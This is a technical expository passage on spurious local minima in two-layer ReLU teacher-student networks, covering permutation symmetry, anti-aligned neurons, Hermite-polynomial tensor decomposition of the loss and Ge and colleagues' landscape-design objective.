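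This argument is exact only for a very wide network, and it covers moving only one group of neurons at a time. A point can be the best choice for each group separately and still be a saddle. At width 6, the point is a local minimum because all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, although the smallest is only 0.0047. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the average smallest eigenvalue rises to 0.039 at width 17. More neurons can share the correction at that width, so each needs to tilt less and distorts its own even half less.

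To escape, the neurons would have to move together. On one possible route, the first neuron shrinks to zero and grows again on the correct side while the others straighten in step, keeping the linear half correct throughout. Halfway along, the even term $\tfrac12|x_1|$ is missing and the loss is at least about $\tfrac18$, five times its value at the minimum. Another route may have a lower peak loss, but plain gradient descent cannot follow any route that requires the loss to increase.

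A linear skip connection, the kind Zimmermann and colleagues study, could supply the $x_1$ term directly, and a reversed neuron would then work as well as a correct one.

### What symmetry makes it possible to calculate

Many entries of the width-6 solution are equal because of a symmetry of the loss. Reordering the student's neurons does not change the loss. If the teacher's weight vectors lie along the axes, reordering the input coordinates does not change it either, because the Gaussian distribution stays the same and the teacher's neurons are only reordered. The loss therefore stays the same under any permutation of the rows and columns of the student's weight matrix.

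Applying the same permutation to the rows and columns of the identity matrix, which is the perfect solution, leaves it unchanged. At width 6 there are $6!=720$ such permutations, and the spurious minimum is unchanged under the 120 that leave the anti-aligned neuron in place. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, found that the minima reached by stochastic gradient descent usually keep a large part of the teacher's symmetry in this way. When they doubled the length of half of the teacher's vectors, which reduced the teacher's symmetry, the critical points kept large parts of the symmetry that remained. The pattern also held for inputs drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$ in each coordinate, but not for inputs from $[0,2]$. Nobody has proved that every spurious minimum follows this pattern.

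The symmetry is useful mainly because it reduces the number of equations. A matrix with one exceptional neuron and otherwise full symmetry has only five distinct entries, whatever its size. The gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry, so a point that is critical among symmetric matrices is critical among all matrices. Finding such a point means solving five equations in five unknowns, where the width $m$ appears only as a number. This is why Arjevani and Field could treat the width as a continuous variable. The tiny eigenvalue at width 6 fits their finding that the family becomes stable only at a width of about 5.71.

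They also expanded the solutions in powers of $m^{-1/2}$. With $k=1$, 2 or 3 anti-aligned neurons, the loss is

$$L=\frac{k}{m}\Big(\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big)+O(m^{-3/2})\approx\frac{0.297\,k}{m}.$$

The splitting into halves gives a short derivation of this formula. For $k=1$, each aligned neuron leans by about $2/m$ towards the neglected axis, which repairs the linear half. The lean also changes the neuron's even half by about $\tfrac1m\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)\,x_1$. The anti-aligned neuron can cancel part of this by leaning $c/m$ towards each of the other axes. The total error is then about

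$$\frac1m\Big(x_1\sum_{j\ge2}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)-\frac c2\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_1)\sum_{j\ge2}x_j\Big),$$

and its mean square is $\tfrac1m\big(1-\tfrac{2c}{\pi}+\tfrac{c^2}{4}\big)$ to leading order. The best choice is $c=4/\pi$, and half the resulting mean square is the loss above. Errors from different anti-aligned neurons are uncorrelated to this order, so their losses add.

For width 6, the leading terms predict leans of $2/m=0.33$ and $4/(\pi m)=0.21$, close to the printed 0.31 and 0.22. The loss formula converges more slowly and gives 0.050, twice the true value.

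Arjevani and Field proved that there is also a family of minima whose loss does not vanish as the network grows. In this family all neurons are reversed, each approximately $-b_i^*+\tfrac2m\sum_jb_j^*$. These vectors still have the same sum as the teacher's, but the loss tends to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\approx0.18$. Gradient descent from the standard random start has not found these minima, and the reason is still unknown. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* shows that the expected starting loss is at least $(1-2/\pi)m$, or about 7.3 at width 20, so training does not avoid them by starting below their loss.

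Symmetry also simplifies the Hessian. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) was the first to calculate its spectrum in this setting precisely enough to compare minima. When $d=m$, the Hessian at a minimum with one anti-aligned neuron has $m^2$ eigenvalues, but at most twelve distinct ones. Most lie near $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$ or $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.41$, and a number proportional to $m$ grow linearly with the width. The global minimum has the same spectrum, up to terms of order $m^{-1/2}$, so in a wide network the curvature around a solution is almost no help in telling whether it is spurious. Arjevani and Field concluded that local curvature alone cannot explain why stochastic gradient descent prefers some minima to others.

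### How many neurons end up reversed

These calculations do not show how often training reaches each family, which Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) measured for the same teacher in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Instead of the weights, they tracked the inner products $b_i\cdot b_j$ and $b_i\cdot b_j^*$, which they call overlaps. The overlaps determine the loss, by the pair formula, and also their own rate of change under gradient descent with very small steps, so they could follow training without storing the weights. At width 17 there are 442 overlaps, whatever the input dimension.

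To find the minima, Huang and colleagues divided the neurons into anti-aligned and aligned groups and assumed that neurons within each group behave alike. This leaves eleven unknown overlaps, which they found numerically for each number $k$ of anti-aligned neurons. The predicted losses form separate levels, and the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs cluster at them. The lengths of the student's vectors also fall into two groups whose sizes match the assumed split.

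The table shows how the runs at width 17 ended. The second column follows from Arjevani and Field's counts, which give $\binom{17}{k}$ minima with $k$ anti-aligned neurons for every arrangement of the correct solution. The last column gives the expected shares if each neuron ended up anti-aligned independently with probability 11.3%, a value chosen to match the success rate.

| Anti-aligned neurons $k$ | Minima per correct solution | Share of runs | Share if neurons were independent |
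|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (success) | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 17 | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 136 | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 680 | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 2,380 | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 or more, or unclassified | – | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The agreement is close, although the calculation uses only one fitted number. This suggests that neurons get reversed almost independently, even though the others have to compensate for each reversal. A run is about one eighth as likely to end at any particular minimum as at one with one fewer anti-aligned neuron, but minima with anti-aligned neurons are so numerous that most runs fail.

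The independence calculation also helps explain why training rarely succeeds in wide networks. If each neuron ends up reversed with probability $p$, training succeeds with probability $(1-p)^m$. Huang and colleagues' success rates imply a $p$ of about 4% at width 10, 11% at width 17 and 14% at width 20. Unless $p$ falls again at larger widths, the number of restarts needed grows at least exponentially with width.

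It also explains why the average loss at spurious minima in Safran and Shamir's results rose from 0.020 at width 9 to 0.033 at width 20. The loss for a fixed number of anti-aligned neurons falls as the network grows, but wider student networks end up with more of these neurons.

The two sets of experiments found similar overall failure rates at most widths. Huang and colleagues found 0.9% at width 6 and 94.8% at width 20, while Safran and Shamir found 0.3% and 94.0%. The largest gap is at width 13, where the rates were 63.9% and 73.0% respectively. With so many runs, that gap is too large to be chance, and the lower figure fits better with those at neighbouring widths.

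### Testing the compensation account

Huang and colleagues similarly explain the minima by compensation, in which the aligned neurons adjust until they cancel the error of the anti-aligned ones and the gradient vanishes. They add that the necessary compensation grows with the number of anti-aligned neurons until the configuration becomes unstable. This cannot always be true, since Arjevani and Field proved that the points with all neurons reversed are minima. Instability also may not be needed to explain why runs rarely end with many anti-aligned neurons, because if neurons reversed independently at width 17, only about 0.2% of runs would have seven or more.

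Changing the activation function provides a better test. If an anti-aligned neuron persists because its even half is still useful, it should not persist with an odd activation function, which has no even half. Huang and colleagues tried the error function, which is odd, at width 12. Training still ended at local minima, but none of them contained anti-aligned neurons. With the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor (0.01 here) instead of setting them to zero, anti-aligned neurons appeared again. Both results fit this explanation, although the error-function test used only a few random starts.

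They also trained students with the length of every weight vector fixed. The usual families remained, and 14.1% of runs at width 17 succeeded, hardly more than without the constraint, so the neurons can evidently compensate by changing direction alone. When the vectors also had to stay perpendicular to one another, the separate loss levels disappeared, but no run at width 17 succeeded, and most final losses lay between 0.18 and 0.30.

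Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because the neurons can no longer adjust their lengths to compensate. But the mirror image described earlier consists of perpendicular vectors of length one, and its linear half is exactly right, so compensation is still possible under the constraint. Another possible explanation is their update rule, which removes from each step every component in the span of the student's own vectors, so the neurons cannot rotate towards one another within that span. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about this rule than about the minima.

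The families do not depend on an exactly orthonormal teacher. Huang and colleagues simulated random teachers at width 17 in 784, 392 and 196 input dimensions. The loss levels became blurrier as the dimension fell, but the runs still clustered around them, and the groups of aligned and anti-aligned neurons remained visible. This supports the suspicion that the minima exist far below the enormous dimensions that Safran and Shamir's proof would need for random teachers. Adding neurons to the student is a more effective way to remove the minima, because it makes many of them unstable.

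### A different trap with two neurons

An anti-aligned neuron stays in place only if there are enough other neurons to compensate for its error. In a network with two neurons, the other neuron would have to turn so far to compensate that it could no longer match its own teacher neuron. Two neurons can still get stuck in a different way if the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, which the orthonormal teacher rules out when all its output weights equal 1.

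Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, mapped the whole loss landscape for two student and two teacher neurons. They assumed unlimited Gaussian data and no biases, and kept the student's output weights at their best values throughout. The loss then depends only on the directions of the two student vectors, which two angles describe, so it can be plotted as a surface.

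When the teacher's output weights are $-1$ and $1$, the surface has spurious local minima at which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. At width 6, by contrast, every teacher neuron has its own student neuron, but one student neuron points the wrong way. When the two-neuron teacher's output weights are both 1, the surface has no spurious local minimum, and every traced path reached the global minimum.

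The result for equal signs depends on the idealised training. When Sandbrink and colleagues trained all the weights and biases by ordinary gradient flow on 10,000 data points, many students of equal-sign teachers got stuck, and they succeeded slightly less often than students of opposite-sign teachers. A trainable bias can push the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive sides beyond all the data, which leaves the neuron either inactive on every example or acting as a linear function. The starting sign of the output weight also matters, since no student that started with the wrong sign matched its teacher in one-neuron experiments. In larger networks, training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised the success rate, mainly because fewer neurons left the range of the data.

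It is less clear how the angle between the two teacher neurons affects the opposite-sign trap. Sandbrink and colleagues report that as the angle grows, the region leading to the spurious minima shrinks in the idealised landscape, but more students get stuck in the finite-data runs. These trends are opposite, although the paper describes them as similar.

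## The squared loss as a sum of tensor decomposition problems

Writing the ReLU as $\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$ splits the loss into an even error and a linear error. Ge and colleagues split it further, into one error for each polynomial degree. Their formula shows which parts of the loss determine the teacher's weight vectors and which parts can be zero even when the student's weights are wrong. It also suggests a simple change to the training problem.

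### Hermite polynomials

Let $z$ be a standard Gaussian number. Two functions $f$ and $g$ are orthogonal if $\mathbb E[f(z)g(z)]=0$, much as two vectors are perpendicular if their inner product is zero. To build the Hermite polynomials, take $1,z,z^2,z^3,\dots$ in turn, subtract from each power whatever makes it overlap with the earlier polynomials, and rescale the result so that its mean square is 1. For example, $z^2$ has mean 1, so $z^2-1$ is orthogonal to the constants. The first five are

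$$h_0=1,\quad h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\quad h_4=\frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}}.$$

Any activation function $\sigma$ with a finite mean square is a weighted sum of these polynomials,

$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{k\ge0}\hat\sigma_k h_k(z),\qquad \hat\sigma_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)h_k(z)],$$

and the weight $\hat\sigma_k$ is its $k$-th *Hermite coefficient*. The index $k$ is the order of the term.

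Hermite polynomials suit this problem because they stay orthogonal when we apply them to two different neurons. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathbb E\big[h_j(u\cdot x)\,h_k(v\cdot x)\big]=\begin{cases}(u\cdot v)^k & j=k,\\ 0 & j\ne k.\end{cases}$$

The proof uses the identity $e^{sz-s^2/2}=\sum_k \frac{s^k}{\sqrt{k!}}h_k(z)$, which can also serve as the definition of the polynomials. A Gaussian input satisfies $\mathbb E[e^{w\cdot x}]=e^{\|w\|^2/2}$, so

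$$\mathbb E\big[e^{s\,u\cdot x-s^2/2}\,e^{t\,v\cdot x-t^2/2}\big]=e^{\frac12\|su+tv\|^2-\frac12s^2-\frac12t^2}=e^{st\,(u\cdot v)}.$$

The right side contains only terms in which $s$ and $t$ have the same power, and $(st)^k$ has coefficient $(u\cdot v)^k/k!$. Expanding the left side and comparing coefficients gives the result.

It follows that $\mathbb E[\sigma(u\cdot x)\sigma(v\cdot x)]=\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^2(u\cdot v)^k$. For the ReLU, this is the pair formula written as a power series in $\cos\theta$.

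### From powers to tensors

A tensor of order $k$ is an array of numbers with $k$ indices. A vector has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and an order-4 tensor in $d$ dimensions has $d^4$ entries. Every vector $v$ gives a tensor $v^{\otimes k}$ of each order, whose entry at position $(i_1,\dots,i_k)$ is the product $v_{i_1}v_{i_2}\cdots v_{i_k}$. For instance, $v^{\otimes2}$ is the matrix $vv^\top$. The inner product of two tensors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For tensors built from single vectors the sum factorises, so

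$$\langle u^{\otimes k},v^{\otimes k}\rangle=(u\cdot v)^k.$$

This is the same power that appeared in the expectation above. Multiplying out the squared error, replacing each expectation by its power series and collecting the terms of each order gives the formula of Ge and colleagues for unit weight vectors,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]=\sum_{k\ge0}\hat\sigma_k^2\,\Big\|\sum_i a_i^*\,b_i^{*\otimes k}-\sum_i a_i\,b_i^{\otimes k}\Big\|^2.$$

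They omit the factor $\tfrac12$, so the left side is $2L$. Noise in the labels would only add a constant.

*Tensor decomposition* is the problem of recovering the individual terms $a_i^*b_i^{*\otimes k}$ from their sum. A student trained on the squared loss has to solve this problem at every order with a nonzero coefficient, using the same vectors each time. For the ReLU, requiring the weight vectors to have unit length loses no generality, because the output weight can absorb the length of the weight vector. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) uses the same expansion to measure how well a student has learned each order of its teacher during training.

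### The coefficients of the ReLU

Since the ReLU equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, its coefficients need only the averages of powers of $z$ over the positive half-line. For $z$, $z^3$ and $z^5$ these are $1$, $2$ and $8$ times $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and for $z^2$ and $z^4$ they are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$. The fourth coefficient, for example, is

$$\hat\sigma_4=\frac{8-6\cdot2+3}{\sqrt{24}\,\sqrt{2\pi}}=-\frac1{\sqrt{48\pi}}\approx-0.081.$$

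The coefficients of orders 0 to 4 are about $0.399$, $0.5$, $0.282$, $0$ and $-0.081$. All odd orders above 1 vanish, because $\tfrac12z$ is the whole odd part of the ReLU. For even $k\ge2$,

$$\hat\sigma_k=(-1)^{(k-2)/2}\,\frac{(k-3)!!}{\sqrt{2\pi\,k!}},$$

where $(k-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $k-3$, and equals 1 for $k=2$.

In a footnote, Ge and colleagues give a different formula that squares the double factorial and leaves out the alternating sign. It has the wrong sign at order 4 and is three times too large at order 6. The squares of all the coefficients must add up to $\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2]=\tfrac12$, but the squares of the footnote's values exceed that total by order 6. The error does not affect their theorem, which holds for any activation function, but the sign matters to anyone who builds a new activation from these coefficients.

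### A rotated student

Take a teacher in two dimensions with weight vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ along the axes, and a student whose vectors are the same pair rotated by an angle $t$,

$$b_1=(\cos t,\sin t),\qquad b_2=(-\sin t,\cos t),$$

with all output weights equal to 1. The squared tensor distances are as follows.

| Order | Squared distance | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4(1-\cos t)$ | $t=0$ |
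| 2 | $0$ | always |
| 4 | $2\sin^2(2t)$ | $t$ is a multiple of 90° |

At order 2, the student's tensor is $b_1b_1^\top+b_2b_2^\top$, which is the identity matrix for any perpendicular pair of unit vectors. More generally, the order-2 tensor of an orthonormal set of vectors determines only the subspace they span. Knowing the subspace still helps when the number of teacher neurons $m$ is far smaller than the input dimension $d$. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) shows that stochastic gradient descent can first find the subspace from order 2 and then the directions within it from a higher order $L$. This takes about $d\,m^{L-1}$ samples, compared with $m\,d^{L-1}$ without the order-2 term.

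Order 4 does determine the directions. The order-4 distance reaches its maximum of 2 at $t=45°$, where each student vector is as far as possible from both axes. It is zero again at $t=90°$, although the student's vectors are then $e_2$ and $-e_1$, and the second has the wrong sign. No even order can distinguish $b$ from $-b$, because an even number of minus signs cancels in every entry of the tensor. For a ReLU network, only order 1 can distinguish them, and its distance at $t=90°$ is 4.

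The loss also weights the order-1 distance by $\hat\sigma_1^2=0.25$ but the order-4 distance by only $\hat\sigma_4^2\approx0.0066$. At $t=45°$ these terms contribute 0.293 and 0.013 to $2L$, so the order-4 term, which determines the directions, is smaller by a factor of 22.

### The width-6 minimum, order by order

The same calculation shows where the error lies at Safran and Shamir's spurious minimum for width 6. The reference value for the third column is the squared length of the teacher's tensor, which is 36 at order 0 and 6 at every other order.

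| Order | Weight $\hat\sigma_k^2$ | Squared distance | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.0006 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2.87 | 38% |
| 6 and above | 0.0046 in total | 4.0 or more at each order | 51% |

The stuck student matches the teacher almost perfectly at orders 0, 1 and 2, and misses by about half at order 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes spurious minima in general as compromises of this kind, which can match the low orders without recovering the teacher's weights. Here the compromise centres on order 1. The other five neurons lean to compensate for the reversed one, which reduces the error at order 1 but increases it at order 4, where the increase adds little to the loss because that order has a small weight.

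### Training with orders 2 and 4 only

If order 1 causes the trouble and order 4 determines the directions, one can try to remove the first and keep the second. The labels still come from a ReLU teacher, but the designer is free to choose the student's activation. For a student activation $\gamma$ with Hermite coefficients $\hat\gamma_k$, the same derivation gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]=\sum_k\Big\|\hat\sigma_k\sum_i a_i^*b_i^{*\otimes k}-\hat\gamma_k\sum_i a_ib_i^{\otimes k}\Big\|^2.$$

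Wherever $\hat\gamma_k=0$, the student has no influence on the term, which becomes a constant. Ge and colleagues therefore chose

$$\gamma(z)=\hat\sigma_2h_2(z)+\hat\sigma_4h_4(z)=\frac{18z^2-15-z^4}{24\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Let $f_k$ be the squared tensor distance at order $k$. The loss is then $\hat\sigma_2^2f_2+\hat\sigma_4^2f_4$ plus a positive constant, so a student with exactly the right weights still predicts the labels badly. This is not a problem, because the polynomial is used only to find the weight vectors, which can then be put back into a ReLU network. The vectors are recovered only up to sign, so a later step has to determine the signs.

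Unlike the ReLU, the polynomial does not scale in proportion to its input, so the output weight can no longer compensate for a change in a weight vector's length. Ge and colleagues reset every weight vector to length one during training. In their simulations, stochastic gradient descent then found the teacher's weights.

The sign of $\hat\sigma_4$ matters here because, with $+0.081$ in place of $-0.081$, the two tensors in the order-4 term would add instead of cancelling. For the rotated student, the squared distance $2\sin^2(2t)$ would become $8-2\sin^2(2t)$, which is largest at the correct directions and smallest at 45°, so training would push the student away from the teacher.

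Ge and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the activation $\tfrac12|z|$ worked, but they do not report the experiments. This function has the same Hermite coefficients as the ReLU except at order 1, where its coefficient is zero. If removing order 1 is enough, then orders 6 and above were not the obstacle, although they account for half of the loss at the width-6 minimum. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) removes orders 0 and 1 from the ReLU before training, leaving $\tfrac12|z|$ minus a constant, and proves recovery for students with many more neurons than the teacher.

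Zimmermann and colleagues proved part of the footnote's observation at matched width. If the teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors all lie in one plane, the loss with activation $\tfrac12|z|$ in both networks has no spurious minima at which the student's output weights are all non-negative. Replacing the teacher's activation with the ReLU changes this loss only by a constant. They conjectured that the result also holds when the teacher's weight vectors span more than two dimensions.

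### The conjecture and its smallest case

Ge and colleagues conjectured that the loss built from orders 2 and 4 has no spurious local minima under mild assumptions on the teacher. In their conclusion, they state it slightly more generally, for any objective $\alpha f_2+\beta f_4$ with reasonable constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a teacher in general position, meaning one without special coincidences among its weights. Nine years later, the conjecture still appears to be open.

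The smallest case can be settled by hand. Let the teacher be $e_1,e_2$ again, fix all output weights at 1, and let the student's unit vectors point at any angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ from $e_1$. With $D=2(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$ and $S=2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, the two distances are

$$f_2=1+\cos D,\qquad f_4=\tfrac12(1+\cos D)^2+1-\cos S\cos D.$$

The derivative of $\hat\sigma_2^2f_2+\hat\sigma_4^2f_4$ with respect to $D$ is

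$$-\sin D\,\big[\hat\sigma_2^2+\hat\sigma_4^2(1+\cos D-\cos S)\big].$$

The bracket is always positive, because $\hat\sigma_2^2$ is twelve times $\hat\sigma_4^2$ and the factor after $\hat\sigma_4^2$ is never below $-1$. So $\sin D=0$ at every critical point, which means the student's vectors are either parallel or perpendicular. The derivative with respect to $S$ is $\hat\sigma_4^2\sin S\cos D$, so $\sin S$ must also be zero. If the vectors are parallel, the loss curves downwards as they separate. If they are perpendicular but 45° away from the axes, it curves downwards as they rotate. The only other critical points are the correct solutions, up to order and signs, so this loss has no spurious minimum and all its saddles are strict.

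Using order 4 alone would be worse, because $f_4$ has a non-strict saddle. When the student's two vectors lie at $22.5°$ on either side of $e_1$, so that both are close to the same teacher vector, the gradient of $f_4$ is zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The point is still not a minimum, because $f_4$ decreases at fourth order along a curved path. Adding $f_2$ pushes the two vectors apart and removes the saddle.

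This calculation covers two neurons with known, equal output weights. The conjecture allows any number of neurons, and training also adjusts the output weights.

### Why known results on tensors did not settle it

By 2017 there were already theorems about the landscape of order-4 tensor decomposition, but for objectives other than the squared distance $f_4$. With all output weights equal to 1 and unit vectors throughout,

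$$f_4=\text{const}-2\sum_{i,j}(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^4+\sum_{j,k}(b_j\cdot b_k)^4.$$

The first sum treats each student vector separately, so with that sum alone the vectors could all converge to the same teacher neuron. The second sum keeps the student's vectors apart.

*Escaping From Saddle Points* proves that its objective, which involves all the student's vectors at once, has no spurious minima when the teacher's vectors are orthonormal. The objective sums $(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2(b_i^*\cdot b_k)^2$ over all $i$ and all pairs $j\ne k$, which penalises two student vectors for overlapping with the same teacher vector. This function is different from $f_4$, so the theorem does not cover the squared distance.

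Other theorems cover only the first sum of $f_4$, for a single vector. The problem is then to maximise $\sum_i(b_i^*\cdot u)^4$ over unit vectors $u$. If the teacher's vectors are orthonormal, the only local maxima are $\pm b_i^*$. An algorithm can find one of them, subtract its tensor from the target and repeat.

Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, extended this to random Gaussian vectors $b_i^*$ that outnumber the dimensions, with $m$ between roughly $d$ and $d^2$. They estimated the expected number of local maxima that lie far from every component and whose value exceeds a threshold slightly above the value at a random starting point. The estimate is far below 1, so with high probability there are none. The objective therefore has exactly $2m$ local maxima above the threshold, one near each $\pm b_i^*/\sqrt d$. Spurious maxima might still exist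 below it.

That theorem does not apply to any part of the conjecture. It concerns one vector at a time, whereas the difficulty in $f_4$ comes from the interaction of all the student's vectors. Ge and colleagues also wanted a result for teachers with at most $d$ neurons. Sanjabi, Baharlouei and colleagues (2019), in *When Does Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition Have No Spurious Local Minima?*, came closer to that kind of teacher. They allowed nearly perpendicular vectors, up to about $\sqrt d$ of them if they are random, with weights that differ by a factor of at most $5/4$, but they too recovered one vector at a time.

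There is some evidence that the joint loss has spurious minima. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition*, ran gradient descent on the order-3 distance with 12 orthonormal target vectors and reported spurious minima with a loss of $\tfrac12$. Such numerical evidence can mislead, because at order 3 second derivatives do not always distinguish saddles from minima. Arjevani and Vinograd (2023), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems*, analysed one such saddle, where the student matches all but one of the target vectors and its last vector is zero. Moving that vector a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the missing target changes the loss from 1 to $(1-\varepsilon^3)^2$, so the loss improves only at third order and gradient descent can stall for a long time.

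Neither finding applies directly, because the ReLU has no order-3 term, and the loss of Ge and colleagues includes order 2 and constrains the weight vectors to unit length. At order 4, *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) constructs a spurious minimum for an orthonormal teacher and a fourth-power activation, but it uses the loss on a few hand-picked inputs instead of the Gaussian population loss. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (2020) constructs a target whose joint loss has a spurious minimum even when the student has more components than necessary. This specially built target does not disprove a claim about teachers in general position, but it means that a proof would have to use the general-position assumption.

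Ge and colleagues expected their order-2-plus-4 loss to be technically hard to analyze. To get a provable guarantee, they designed another objective, $G$, which also uses order 4 but replaces the squared distance with terms whose critical points they could classify.

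## Designing an objective without spurious minima

To design the objective $G$, Ge and colleagues reversed the usual order of work. Instead of taking a loss and studying its minima, they looked for a function with minima they could control, and then checked that the training data are enough to compute it. They call this *landscape design*, and it makes three demands on the objective:

1. Every local minimum is a global minimum.
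2. Every global minimum gives the teacher's weights, up to the order of the neurons and a known transformation such as a change of sign.
3. One can estimate the objective's value and gradient from samples.

Any two of these are easy to satisfy. A constant function meets the first and third. The ordinary squared loss meets the second and third when the teacher's vectors are orthonormal. The squared distance between the student's and the teacher's weight vectors meets the first and second, but computing it requires knowing the teacher's weights.

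Ge and colleagues describe some terms in $G$ as regularisers, but their purpose differs from that of most regularisers in machine learning. Weight decay, for example, adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss so that a network trained on limited data predicts better on new inputs. The regularisers in $G$ are needed even with unlimited data, because they remove bad minima. They also leave the network unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that landscape design changes the objective and not what the network can express, whereas adding neurons changes the network.

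The only variables in $G$ are the student's weight vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $B$. $G$ contains no prediction $\hat y$ and no student output weights, so it does not measure prediction error. Once $B$ is known, fitting the output weights is a linear regression.

### What the data can estimate

Assume for now that there are as many teacher neurons as input dimensions ($m=d$), that the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal, and that its output weights are positive. Suppose we multiply each label by the Hermite polynomial $h_k(v\cdot x)$, for a unit vector $v$ of our choice, and average over the data. Hermite polynomials of different orders are uncorrelated, so only the order-$k$ part of each teacher neuron contributes:

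$$\mathbb E\big[y\,h_k(v\cdot x)\big]=\hat\sigma_k\sum_i a_i^*\,(b_i^*\cdot v)^k.$$

The left side can be estimated from examples alone, even though the right side depends on the unknown teacher. Mean-zero label noise averages out. Combining several orders gives sums of other polynomials in $b_i^*\cdot v$. A similar calculation with two vectors $v$ and $w$ gives sums of products such as $(b_i^*\cdot v)^2(b_i^*\cdot w)^2$.

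An order $k$ with $\hat\sigma_k=0$ contributes nothing to the average, so Ge and colleagues' informal statement that any polynomial is available in this way is slightly too broad. The ReLU has $\hat\sigma_k=0$ for every odd $k$ above 1, which rules out those orders. Orders 1 and 2 do not always determine the directions, so $G$ uses order 4 for both of its data-dependent terms.

A more serious limitation is that the formula multiplies each teacher neuron's term by its output weight $a_i^*$, which is unknown at this stage. We can therefore estimate weighted sums over the teacher's neurons but not unweighted ones.

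### A penalty for sharing a teacher direction

The first term of $G$ comes from *Escaping From Saddle Points*, whose objective for unit vectors $b_j$ is

$$P(B)=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq k}(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2\,(b_i^*\cdot b_k)^2.$$

For each student vector $b_j$, the squares $(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2$ add up to 1 over the teacher's directions $b_i^*$. A student vector along one teacher direction has a square of 1 for that direction and 0 for the others, while one halfway between two directions has a square of $\tfrac12$ for each. The penalty is zero only if no two student vectors have nonzero squares for the same direction. Since there are $d$ student vectors and $d$ directions, each vector must then lie along a different teacher direction, which is the correct solution up to order and signs.

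To see why $P$ has no other local minima, we can vary one student vector and hold the others fixed. The *load* of a direction is the total share that the other vectors have in it. The penalty on the varied vector is twice the average load of the directions it occupies, weighted by its share in each. At a minimum, the vector therefore occupies only directions with the lowest load.

Now suppose that two student vectors overlap at a critical point. There are two cases:

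- Both vectors are spread over several directions. Rotating the two of them slightly changes the penalty by an amount proportional to the product of the two rotations, because the zero gradient cancels the other second-order terms. Reversing one rotation reverses the sign of this change, so one of the two combinations lowers the penalty.
- One vector lies exactly on a teacher direction. The second vector then sees a load of at least 1 there. But the $d-1$ vectors other than the second have a total share of only $d-1$ to spread over $d$ directions, so some direction has a load below 1. Turning the second vector towards it lowers the penalty.

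Either way, the point is a strict saddle. *Escaping From Saddle Points* also compared this objective with the squared tensor distance in simulations with ten components. Gradient descent on $P$ always converged within 10,000 steps. Gradient descent on the squared distance sometimes didn't, and it often made little progress for long periods.

### Unequal output weights

The data give access only to the weighted version of this penalty,

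$$P'(B)=\sum_i a_i^*\sum_{j\neq k}(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2\,(b_i^*\cdot b_k)^2.$$

If the output weights are positive, the objective's global minima are still the correct solutions. A negative weight would reward sharing that direction instead of penalizing it, which is the main reason for assuming positive weights. But Ge and colleagues found that spurious minima appear once the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest.

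Their counterexample has four teacher vectors along the axes $e_1,\dots,e_4$. The first has output weight 1 and the others have weight $2+\delta$, for any positive $\delta$. The student's vectors are

$$b_1=b_2=e_1,\qquad b_3=e_2,\qquad b_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_3+e_4).$$

Two student vectors sit on the first teacher vector, and a single student vector covers both the third and the fourth. For $b_1$, the relevant quantity is now the weighted load, which is the load on each direction multiplied by its output weight. With $\delta=1$, the weighted loads are as follows.

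| Direction | Output weight | Load from $b_2,b_3,b_4$ | Price for $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_2$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $e_3$ | 3 | ½ | 1.5 |
| $e_4$ | 3 | ½ | 1.5 |

The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ share a direction, which already has the smallest penalty coefficient for each of them. The other two student vectors overlap with none of the others, so moving them cannot directly lower the penalty. The penalty is 2, since the sum counts the pair $b_1, b_2$ twice, and no small change lowers it. With equal weights, $e_3$ and $e_4$ would each have a penalty coefficient of $\tfrac12$, and either $b_1$ or $b_2$ would move away from the shared direction.

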